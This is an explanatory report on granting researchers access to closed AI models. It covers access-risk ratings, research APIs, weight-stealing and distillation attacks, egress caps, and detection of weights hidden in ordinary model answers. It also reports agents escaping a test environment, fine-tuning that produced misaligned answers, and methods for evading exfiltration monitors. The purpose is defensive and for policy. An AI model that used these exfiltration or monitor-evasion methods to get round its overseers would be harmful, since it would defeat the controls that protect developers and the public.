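Longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time, because staff have to supervise them, and may delay the release. The model may also change during the 20 days, so the version the evaluators tested may differ from the one customers get. Deeper access, such as log-probabilities, can save some time. But Charnock and colleagues don't think time or documents can fully replace access. A backdoor may be very hard to find with queries even if the evaluator has the entire training set.

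Outside researchers' access can be tightly limited even after a serious incident. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, held in 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they couldn't test their explanations on it, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

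### What each kind of access puts at risk

Hurel and colleagues produced an "Access–Risk Matrix" for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It rates each kind of access by how much it would help an attacker. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. Medium means the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main route, and low means it contributes only indirectly.

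The matrix has seven risk categories, plus "weaponisation", which means using the model to cause real-world harm. Below, "rebuilding" means learning enough about the developer's methods to make a similar model, and "lingering access" means a login that still works after the evaluation ends. A dash means Hurel and colleagues gave no rating.

| Access | Theft | Rebuilding | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental leak | Stolen login | Lingering access |
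|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Med | Low | – | High | Med | Low | Med | Med |
| Reading internals | High | Med | – | Med | Med | High | Med | – |
| Changing internals | Med | – | High | High | High | Med | Med | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Med | – | Med | Med | Med |
| Training data | – | High | Med | Low | Med | High | Med | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Med | Low | Med | Low | High | Med | – |
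| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Med | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Med | Low | Med | Low | Med | Med | High | High |

Write access, the ability to change a model's internals, has four high ratings, more than any other kind. Hurel and colleagues rank it the most dangerous because it lets an attacker alter the model directly. A jailbreak, which tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, ends with the session, but someone with write access could remove that training or plant a backdoor, and the change would affect everyone who used the model afterwards.

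That danger arises only if the altered version reaches other people. A developer can let the evaluator fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's own servers, then delete that copy afterwards. Hurel and colleagues recommend isolating fine-tuning this way. The evaluator could still misuse the altered copy while it has access.

The matrix rates reading as a greater risk than writing for theft of the weights. It puts reading activations and reading the weights in the same row, although only reading the weights gives someone the model directly. A developer deciding whether to let researchers see activations would need to assess the two separately and consider how much of the weights someone could reconstruct from what an interface returns.

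The ratings come from published research, reported incidents and discussions with experts, including staff from AI companies. Hurel and colleagues call them "indicative" and expect them to change. The overall ranking isn't calculated by a formula and doesn't always follow from the individual ratings. For example, Hurel and colleagues describe queries and evaluation data as the lowest-risk kinds of access, but configuration is the only kind without a high rating. Google supported the project and has a direct interest in the subject, because it would have to grant this sort of access to its own models. The report states that its views are not necessarily Google's.

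### Studying open-weight models instead

Researchers could avoid these risks by studying open-weight models instead. Much of the evidence for deeper access comes from such models, including the experiments by Che and colleagues and by Sheshadri and colleagues. Open-weight models are good for developing a method and learning how it fails. They may be all a researcher needs to answer a question about language models in general.

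Open-weight models work less well as substitutes when the question is about a particular closed model. Closed models tend to be more capable, so a dangerous ability may appear in one before any open-weight model has it. Even when two models are equally capable, a finding about one may not hold for the other. Che and colleagues worked only with versions of Llama 3 8B and warn that other models may behave differently.

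AuditBench's main experiments all used the same Llama model, but the results varied with how each version was given its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used documents describing the behaviour for some versions and example conversations for others. The best black-box tool found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in the first group and much less often in the second. If results vary this much between versions of one model, a researcher can't safely assume that what they learned from Llama applies to Claude.

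Researchers also can't verify a company's claims about its own product by studying open-weight models. To find out whether the filters around a closed model work, someone has to test those filters.

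## Research through an interface, and what the outputs give away

In *Structured Access* (2022), AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep the weights of powerful models and let people use the models through controlled interfaces. Developers had mostly seen a choice between publishing a model and keeping it to themselves. OpenAI had tried something in between with GPT-3, which outsiders could query over the internet but not download, and Shevlane argued for making this a general way to release powerful models.

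Shevlane proposed that the developer limit what people can do with the model and stop them from getting round the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. He thought both would be easier on the developer's own servers than with software running on a user's machine.

He was mainly worried about misuse. Such a system suits researchers poorly, because many of them want to modify the model and work out how it functions. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager asked what researchers need from structured access, which in effect meant asking how many of these limits a developer could lift without losing control of the weights.

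### A research API

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. With a research API, the researcher's program sends a prompt and some settings, such as how many tokens to produce. The developer's servers run the model and return the answer, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. The developer can also turn off the filters or provide a version of the model without refusal training for trusted researchers.

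Access through an interface is enough for many tests of dangerous abilities, but researchers can't use it to find out which calculations inside the model led to an answer, or whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. They also have to trust that the servers ran the right model.

Companies already sell some of this access. OpenAI's public API has returned up to 20 log-probabilities per position for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, although o1, the company's first reasoning model, launched without them. Companies offer closed frontier models with fewer filters only by private arrangement, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic have made with government institutes. Charnock and colleagues note that some recent evaluators could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

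### Fine-tuning without receiving the result

To use a fine-tuning service, the researcher uploads a file of example conversations. The company usually screens the file, trains a copy of the model on it and returns a name for the new version. The researcher uses that name in later requests, and the changed weights never leave the company's servers.

Researchers can make real discoveries this way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

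But they couldn't look inside GPT-4o to find out why. OpenAI's researchers, who had that access, later linked the behaviour to activation patterns they described as misaligned personas.

The company also chooses the loss function, so outsiders can't run experiments that need a different one. Its screening may reject data an evaluator needs, which is why Charnock and colleagues specify unfiltered fine-tuning. But companies have a good reason to screen the training data. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

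Charnock and colleagues mention GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud as a closed model that customers can fine-tune. Unfiltered fine-tuning of a company's newest model is probably rare, if it happens at all, since most outside evaluators have not even had the full set of black-box options.

### Sending the experiment to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research facility based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs large models that researchers can experiment on remotely. They write their experiments with NNsight, a free programming library. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues describe both in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024).

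Suppose a researcher wants to know where in a model the word "Paris" gets connected to France. Given "Paris is the capital of", the model answers "France". The researcher writes a short program that runs this prompt but, at layer 40, replaces the activations for "Paris" with those for "Rome". If the answer changes to "Italy", the model was still using the activations at that position to produce the country. If the answer stays "France", the information had already moved to later words. Repeating the swap at every layer shows roughly where this happens.

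In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the model is already loaded on NDIF's servers and runs there, not on the researcher's computer. NNsight records the steps as a graph of operations and sends the graph to NDIF. The servers run the prompt, make the swap and return only the values the researcher marked for saving. In this case, those might be two numbers, the probabilities of "France" and "Italy".

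NDIF has hosted Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model would need eleven H100 chips just to fit in memory. Many researchers can share one loaded copy, which suits short experiments much better than long training runs that change the whole model.

This works because the models' weights are already public. If a researcher asked NDIF to return part of the weights, that would reveal nothing secret. A company offering a closed model this way would have to check what every submitted program could send back, which is hard when researchers can write almost any program.

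Charnock and colleagues cite work suggesting that activations and gradients could also help someone recover a model's internal parameters, or even its weights. Someone who sees enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can try to train a copy of that layer. One set of activations from every layer of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 4 megabytes per token, so a cap on outgoing data would restrict activations long before it restricted text.

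A more cautious service could return only final results, much as some health-data services return statistics but not patients' records. The Paris experiment would still work, because it needs little output. Exploratory research would suffer more, because researchers often don't know which activations matter until they have looked at many of them.

No company is publicly known to offer a closed frontier model through NDIF or anything like it. The "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues asked for in 2024 therefore exists mainly for models that anyone can download.

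### One layer of a production model

Even a basic API can leak some of the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models from the models' outputs.

The final layer turns the model's last activations into logits by multiplying them by a matrix of weights:

*z* = *W h*

Here *h* is a list of *d* activations, *z* is the list of logits, and *W* has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The number *d*, called the hidden dimension, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a hidden dimension of 16,384.

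Every possible *z* is a combination of the *d* columns of *W*, so the logits can't vary freely. If there were three tokens and two activations, each answer would give a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one flat plane. Enough points reveal that the plane is flat, and so that *d* is 2. The angle of the plane also says a lot about *W*. It can't determine *W* completely, because for any invertible matrix *A*:

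*W h* = (*W A*)(*A*⁻¹ *h*)

The matrices *W* and *W A* produce exactly the same logits, so an outsider can't tell which one the company uses.

Apart from this ambiguity, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of Ada and Babbage, two small and already old OpenAI models, for under $20. The models' hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension, which OpenAI asked them not to publish, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

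This is a small part of a large model. In one the shape of Llama 3.1 405B, the final layer would have:

128,256 × 16,384 ≈ 2.1 billion weights

That is about 0.5% of the total, and nobody can run a model without the rest. The hidden dimension still gives a competitor a clue to the model's size.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before the paper came out. The attack had relied on combining log-probabilities with a setting that lets users make chosen tokens more or less likely, and the companies restricted what the two could reveal together. Carlini and colleagues also considered adding random noise to the returned numbers, which would make the attack more expensive but also make honest researchers' measurements less precise.

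### Copying the abilities instead

Distillation is a much larger leak, because the copier ends up with a working model. A student model learns to predict what the teacher model would write. If the API returns log-probabilities, the student can learn from those as well, by minimising:

*L* = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the teacher gives to token *i* and *qᵢ* is the student's. If the teacher is split 60–40 between two words, its text shows only the word it happened to pick, while the log-probabilities show both. Hurel and colleagues accordingly list logits as well as finished answers as material for a copy, and they class distillation as a form of model theft.

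Text alone is enough, however, and the most valuable text is the model's reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's prompts had asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it.

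The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are far higher. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), they include more than 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days of July and more than 23 million by Moonshot between May and July. Better detection could explain some of the increase.

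The methods had changed too. Infobae reports that the operators linked to Alibaba, whose campaign was the largest, added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude show its reasoning. Over ten days, Moonshot secretly used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, and gave the customers Claude's answers. Traffic like this is hard to recognise as distillation because real people wrote the questions.

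OpenAI reported smaller numbers, but it counted only requests that matched a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. It saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found related activity across more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but couldn't tell whether everyone involved was working together. It also said the attempts were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

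A convenience in the API exposed the hidden reasoning. OpenAI sends the reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, and the software returns it with the next request, so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated the models into writing out the contents, without breaking the encryption. In some cases, they did this by giving a model a block from a different conversation.

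Independent security researchers had found related flaws at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reported them to the companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies responded. Their work is the best independent evidence that hidden reasoning could leak, although it can't show who exploited the flaws or how much they took.

### How far to trust the accusations

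The US government has taken the companies' side. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese developers of running such campaigns and describes distillation as the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". It also claims that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

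The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, and R1 came out at the beginning of that year. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use. These problems don't rule out the campaigns, but they make the advisory a poor guide to how much distillation contributed to any particular Chinese model.

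Companies outside China also use distillation. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own model. But Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5, so using it doesn't require thousands of fake accounts.

It's also unclear how much hiding the reasoning helps. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, reports a test of whether attackers could recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. The attacks worked 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, before OpenAI strengthened its defences, and 0.2% of the time on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test measured how well the reasoning stayed hidden, not how well hiding it stopped attackers from copying the model's abilities.

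In a second, more direct experiment, OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw what a normal user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the first usually did better after the initial training. After further training, it did better only with the largest amount of computing power tested, and with less, the second did better. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. But these results suggest that a distiller could get much of the benefit from ordinary answers, which a company can't hide from its customers.

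### What the defences cost honest researchers

Fraudsters often pose as researchers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fake accounts. Real students and security researchers now face the stricter checks too.

Limits on queries are a problem for anyone studying rare behaviour. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 answers, a researcher needs:

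log 0.05 / log 0.9999 ≈ 30,000 queries

One researcher would need more than five weeks for this at roughly 800 prompts a day, the average pace of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba. A researcher who went faster would be sending many similar prompts about one narrow subject, which is close to Anthropic's description of a distillation attack. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators limited to the commercial product may not be able to collect enough answers for statistically significant results.

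Other defences remove useful tools. Anthropic now prevents new accounts from editing Claude's earlier context, according to CNN Chile. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), OpenAI's API discards the reasoning that follows an earlier message if the user edits that message. In AuditBench, some of the most effective ways to uncover hidden behaviour involved writing the beginning of the model's reply. Restrictions on editing conversations could rule out similar methods on closed models.

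Anthropic puts the false positive rate of its new system below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Even a rate this low could matter to researchers who study how a model reasons. They probably get more than their share of the errors, because they ask the model to explain its reasoning far more often than someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. CNN Chile reports that since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests in areas where it considers false positives this rare.

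The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the data less valuable. This could damage research more than any other defence. A researcher mistaken for a distiller would unknowingly measure a deliberately degraded model and might publish the results, whereas a blocked researcher would at least know that something had gone wrong.

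Hiding a model's reasoning especially hurts safety work. Charnock and colleagues write that the raw chain of thought can help evaluators tell a refusal or an unusually poor performance from a lack of ability. They include it in AL1, but Hurel and colleagues put it in AL2, which would hide it from evaluators with the least access. O'Shei argues on his personal blog that hiding the reasoning also hurts paying customers, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

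Developers could exempt researchers they have vetted from most of these restrictions. That would help contracted evaluators and government institutes, which already deal with developers directly. It would do less for academics who are unknown to a developer or whose research has embarrassed it.

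## Limiting what can leave the machines that hold the weights

The defences built into an API mostly depend on recognising an attacker, for example by spotting a fake account or a suspicious run of prompts. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time, works even if nobody notices the attack. Stolen weights have to leave under the same low cap as all other data, so a terabyte would take a long time to send.

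### How long a copy takes

The time an attacker needs is:

time to copy = file size ÷ compression ÷ outbound rate

Compression is how many times smaller the attacker can make the file. The outbound rate is how much data the attacker can send out per day. For a one-terabyte file at one gigabyte a day:

1,000 GB ÷ 1 ÷ 1 GB per day = 1,000 days

An attacker could first shrink the file fourfold, for instance by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two. This would damage the model somewhat, but it would save a lot of time:

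1,000 GB ÷ 4 ÷ 1 GB per day = 250 days

Without a cap, a connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry the uncompressed file in about 13 minutes.

The rate in the formula is the total across every exit. If ten servers could each send out a gigabyte a day, the 250 days would become 25. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme version, in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can intervene. If a leak takes years, the model may no longer be worth having by the time it is complete.

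So a cap buys time rather than making theft impossible. How much time is enough depends on the attacker. A criminal group might give up after a few months, but the most capable states can spend years on an operation. Holding them off for ten years, assuming fourfold compression, would take a much tighter cap:

250 GB ÷ 3,650 days ≈ 68 MB per day

### What research fits under a cap

A token of text takes up about four bytes, so ordinary answers can add up to the size of a model:

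250 billion tokens × 4 bytes = 1 terabyte

Rinberg and colleagues write that hundreds of gigabytes a day often flow in and out of the data centres that serve models. A cap on outgoing data tight enough to delay a thief for months would cut off most of a popular service's customers.

Researchers need much less. At 1,000 tokens each, the answers to the 30,000 queries needed to study a one-in-10,000 behaviour come to 120 megabytes, or about an eighth of a one-gigabyte daily allowance. The egress limit would not restrict the researcher, although a limit on queries might.

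The allowance runs out much faster when researchers want more than text. The figures below assume a model with 100 layers, 16,384 activations per layer and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. They count two bytes for each activation or logit, and eight for each log-probability together with its token.

| What leaves | Size per token | Tokens per day under a 1 GB cap |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 bytes | 250 million |
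| Text with 20 log-probabilities | 164 bytes | 6 million |
| All logits | 257 kilobytes | 3,900 |
| Activations from every layer | 3.3 megabytes | 305 |

Activations for a million tokens would take up 3.3 terabytes, more than three times the size of the weights. A cap on outgoing data high enough to allow that would also allow someone to copy out the weights. Full gradients are an even bigger problem, because each one is as large as the weight file.

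White-box analysis therefore has to run inside the protected system, with only summaries leaving. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer's activations reveal that the model is lying. They could train a simple probe there on activations from a million tokens. The probe would have one number for each of the layer's 16,384 activations, about 33 kilobytes in all. The researcher could take out the probe and a record of its accuracy.

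A cap on outgoing data suits exploratory work less well, because even a remote screen sends data out. A video stream of one megabit per second would send 3.6 gigabytes in an eight-hour day, so researchers under a one-gigabyte cap would have to use a text-only connection or travel to the site.

A cap that lets out the 33-kilobyte probe would also let out 33 kilobytes of trade secrets. Statistical offices deal with a similar problem by having people check results before release.

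### Weight Enclaves

The draft SL5 standard caps how much data can leave the Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models, as a last line of defence against a state with a billion dollars to spend. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that an intruder who takes over a server can't change it in the settings. The company also monitors traffic, looks for hidden messages and tests whether it can smuggle data out itself, but the cap should hold even if all of these measures fail.

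Training, fine-tuning and interpretability research take place inside the enclave. The draft suggests saving bandwidth by processing outputs before they leave, for example by combining results or removing the model's reasoning from its answers. Removing the reasoning would be awkward for outside evaluators, who are supposed to see it even at AL1 and would have to read it inside the enclave.

Each enclave occupies a single site, and no network directly connects enclaves. Data too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives with physical safeguards. Training one model across several sites could therefore be impractical, because the sites would normally exchange gradients over a network. Thiergart and colleagues mention a daily exchange by drive for one type of training but call the idea speculative.

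The drives also bypass the cap. One drive can carry an entire model, so its safety depends on the encryption and the people handling it. In the draft, the drives are mainly for transfers between a company's own enclaves. Sending 3.3 terabytes of activations to a university would be much harder to secure, because nothing would limit what the data revealed once the university decrypted it.

The draft's main stated assumption is that the models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they aren't, the company needs other controls. Small models can easily fail to meet this condition. Under a one-gigabyte daily cap, an attacker could copy out a model with 8 billion weights, at one byte each, in eight days, or in two days after fourfold compression. If developers find ways to put dangerous abilities into much smaller models, egress limits will protect those models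 poorly.

Thiergart and colleagues have not settled on actual limits, which would depend on the size of the model and the attacker the company wants to stop. They also have not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

### Anthropic's limits

At least one developer already uses egress limits. Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They include more than 100 security controls, among them "preliminary" limits on data leaving the computing environments that hold the weights. In its accompanying report, Anthropic calls this control experimental, whereas many of the others follow established practice at other companies.

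Anthropic combines the cap with detection, so security systems can block the traffic if an unusual amount of data starts leaving. The company expected the limits to eventually be low enough that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out unnoticed. This implies that the limits were not yet that low in May 2025.

To set up the limits, engineers had to work out what data was leaving and why, and Anthropic credits this work with improving its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The company also sees the limits as preparation for moving weights to air-gapped networks if that becomes necessary.

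ASL-3 covers threats from ordinary insiders but not from "sophisticated" ones, whom Anthropic defines as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it temporarily. An outside researcher doing white-box work would probably count as sophisticated. Anthropic separately requires anyone who needs the weights themselves to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically.

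Anthropic promised to keep improving the limits, but outsiders can't easily tell how much they have changed since. The company didn't announce the rate, so outsiders can't put it into the formula. Progress has been more visible in standards and research. Anthropic staff contributed to the SL5 draft, which turns an experimental control into a hardware requirement. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote two studies on a problem that a cap alone can't solve for a company with millions of customers.

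### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A company that sells a model's answers has to let a lot of text out, and an attacker who controls one of its servers could hide the weights in that text. If the model assigns almost equal probabilities to "big" and "large" as the next word, the attacker's software could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The answer would read normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer could recover the hidden data.

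Rinberg and colleagues propose catching messages hidden in a model's answers by running the model again. The model chooses between likely tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value, called a seed. Given the same prompt and seed, a server that hasn't been tampered with should nearly always choose the same tokens. The company logs each prompt, seed and answer, and a separate trusted server reruns a random sample. A mismatch may mean that someone chose a token to carry a message. Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time.

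Honest servers cause some mismatches too, since small rounding differences between runs can tip a close choice the other way. This leaves an attacker some room to hide. In tests on an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues estimated that an undetected attacker could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity to carry information. For a service sending out a terabyte a day, this has the same effect as a much lower cap:

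1,000 GB ÷ (1,000 GB per day × 0.005) = 200 days

Without the checks, copying the weights would take about a day. The calculation assumes that the weights can't be compressed; fourfold compression would reduce the 200 days to 50. It also assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the logs, predict which answers the company will check or compromise the trusted server. Rinberg and colleagues say that the method can't protect the weights by itself.

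The earlier method lets each company decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, which is to sound the alarm at the first token the earlier method rates dangerous. The alarm went off on nearly every stream of honest traffic and completely missed attackers who didn't know the seed.

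Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers. In tests on four open-weight models, it caught every simulated attack by someone without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch, because they could change only the closest choices, where honest servers also make mistakes. On one model, the method never caught them within 250 answers, even when they leaked about 0.03 bits per token, the fastest rate tested on that model.

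At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that small secrets can still get out. This matters when weights are moved on encrypted drives, because someone who steals a drive then needs only the key.

An attacker could also hide a message in research results by replacing the last few digits of a published activation, which look like noise. Rounding the numbers would remove most of the space for a message, but it would make the results less precise.

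### Who reviews an outsider's code

Researchers have to get their programs into an enclave before they can take results out. Under the SL5 draft, the AI chips enforce the rule on testing and signing by blocking anything unsigned from running. Data from outside goes to a separate staging area for automated screening, and a person reviews at least some of what the software flags.

This could be particularly awkward for safety evaluators. Thiergart and colleagues want the screening to catch jailbreak attempts, but an evaluator testing a model's safeguards would submit many of them, so someone would have to deliberately let them through.

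The developer's engineers are the obvious reviewers, since they know the system and would be responsible for a leak. But they would see the evaluator's tests in advance, and a developer unhappy with how an evaluation was going could delay the next approval. An independent reviewer, perhaps at a government institute, would avoid some of these problems but would need detailed knowledge of the developer's software, so there would be another outsider to vet.

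Review is also difficult to do well because a series of operations can leak data even if each one looks harmless. Thiergart and colleagues write that current systems lack ways to prevent this. They suggest having the chip check that operations run in an approved order, or allowing only larger combined operations that someone has already tested. Either would suit a developer who runs the same workload repeatedly better than a researcher who often tries new things.

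If testing and signing delayed each experiment by two working days, and each experiment depended on the result of the last, evaluators could run at most ten experiments in a 20-day evaluation, and only two if they had a week, like those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic offers some evidence that stricter review needn't be slow. Under ASL-3, it requires signatures and extra reviews for some code changes, uses Claude to help check routine ones, and reports no significant loss of engineering speed. But this is the company's own assessment, and it covers mostly familiar changes by its own staff. An outsider's program for altering a model's activations would almost certainly be unfamiliar. Relying on an AI reviewer would also carry a risk, since the SL5 draft warns that attackers may write code specifically to fool one.

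Approving a set of adjustable programs in advance might help more. A researcher could then swap activations or train a probe at any layer without a new review each time. For other experiments, they could write and debug the program on an open-weight model of similar design and submit only the finished version. This would catch typos before the two-day review, but a researcher who wanted to follow up on a surprising result would still have to wait for another review.

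## How statistics and health data are opened to researchers

Statistical offices and health services have decades of experience with outsiders who need to run their own programs on confidential records. They can't publish the records because they describe real people and businesses, but academics can learn things from them that the published tables don't show. The usual solution is a trusted research environment, a controlled computing setting where approved researchers analyse records they cannot download. Researchers work there in person or over a network, and in a well-run environment someone checks the results before the researchers can take them out.

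### The Five Safes

According to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023), most British arrangements for giving researchers access to statistics and health data follow the Five Safes, a framework the Office for National Statistics developed to describe its own research laboratory. Each "safe" is a question about one part of an arrangement.

| Safe | Question | Typical control |
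|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this a lawful and sensible use of the data? | A committee reviews the proposal |
| People | Will the researchers use the data properly? | Training and background checks |
| Data | Could someone identify a person from the data? | Removing names, giving an area instead of an address |
| Settings | Does the facility prevent misuse and mistakes? | A locked room, or a platform that blocks downloads |
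| Outputs | Could the results reveal something about a person? | Staff check the results before release |

An organisation can work on each question separately but has to judge the answers together. If anyone can download a file, the organisation has no control over people or settings, so the data itself must be harmless. Vetted researchers working in a locked room can be given much more detailed data. The Five Safes website also distinguishes managerial controls, which cover projects, people and settings, from statistical controls, which cover data and outputs.

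Felix Ritchie, who helped develop the framework, has since questioned whether its five parts should be treated equally. In *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, he and Tava suggest that the project should come first, because it raises the question of whether the research is worth the loss of privacy. The other four parts are mostly about how to carry out that decision. Ritchie and Tava admit that the benefit is very hard to calculate.

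### One project at a US data centre

In the United States, researchers can work with confidential data at Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), secure facilities that the Census Bureau runs with other agencies and host institutions such as universities. For example, an economist could use confidential surveys of individual factories to study whether those that install robots go on to pay their workers more.

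The economist drafts a proposal with help from the centre's administrator. The Census Bureau then reviews its scientific merit, its feasibility, the risk of disclosure and whether the project needs non-public data, according to slides from the University of Oklahoma (2022). The tax authority may also have to review it because the project uses economic data on businesses. The project must also benefit the Census Bureau, which Georgetown FSRDC (2019) lists as a legal requirement. The economist might meet this requirement by finding errors in the survey.

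The economist then undergoes a background investigation, which includes fingerprinting. If they pass and take an oath of confidentiality, they receive Special Sworn Status, which in effect makes them an unpaid employee of the Census Bureau. The process usually takes two to three months, and about a month longer for someone who isn't a US citizen. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the data files typically take about six weeks to become available to an approved project. If the two steps happened one after the other, the economist would wait roughly three and a half to four and a half months after the proposal was approved.

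Researchers work in a laboratory with a camera and may not bring in electronic devices. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Apply for Access to Restricted-Use Census Bureau Microdata*, all researcher access to restricted-use data takes place at the centres. Other data services let researchers connect from their own desks, which is more convenient but means nobody can see who is at the keyboard.

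When the economist has a result, staff check that it doesn't reveal confidential data before it leaves the building. The Census Bureau wants projects to focus on statistical models rather than tables. An estimate of how robots affect wages summarises thousands of factories, but a single cell in a table by county and industry might cover only one.

A researcher who breaks the rules may lose the project, pay a fine of up to $250,000 or go to prison for up to five years, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Chicago Research Data Center*. These penalties matter because researchers see individual records and could remember one, which output checking can't prevent.

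### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patients' medical records, relies less on the researcher's discretion because researchers never browse the records. They write their code using dummy data, which consists of invented patient records with the same structure as the real ones. When the code works, they submit it, and the platform runs it on the real records. They get back results such as counts and averages, after a check that these don't reveal information about individual patients.

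The platform also publishes a log of every run, showing which project ran which code and when. A researcher who secretly looked up a politician's illnesses would therefore leave evidence. The log also makes it harder to try twenty analyses and report only the most exciting one.

This design makes data problems harder to find. If a nurse once typed a blood pressure of 1,200 instead of 120, a medical researcher wouldn't find the error in the dummy data. They might notice an odd average, but they would then have to write more code to find the cause. At an FSRDC, a researcher could open the file and look for the error directly.

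### How an average gives away a salary

Results can reveal a person's details without including that person's record. Suppose 12 people in a department earn 50,000 on average, and the same group without one of them averages 48,000:

12 × 50,000 = 600,000

11 × 48,000 = 528,000

600,000 − 528,000 = 72,000

The missing person earns 72,000. Statisticians call this differencing.

The most common protection is a minimum count. Many data services withhold any figure that describes fewer than five or ten people, depending on the service. That wouldn't help here, because both groups have more than ten people. Rounding would help somewhat. If the service rounded both averages to the nearest thousand, an outsider could work out only that the salary was between about 60,500 and 83,500.

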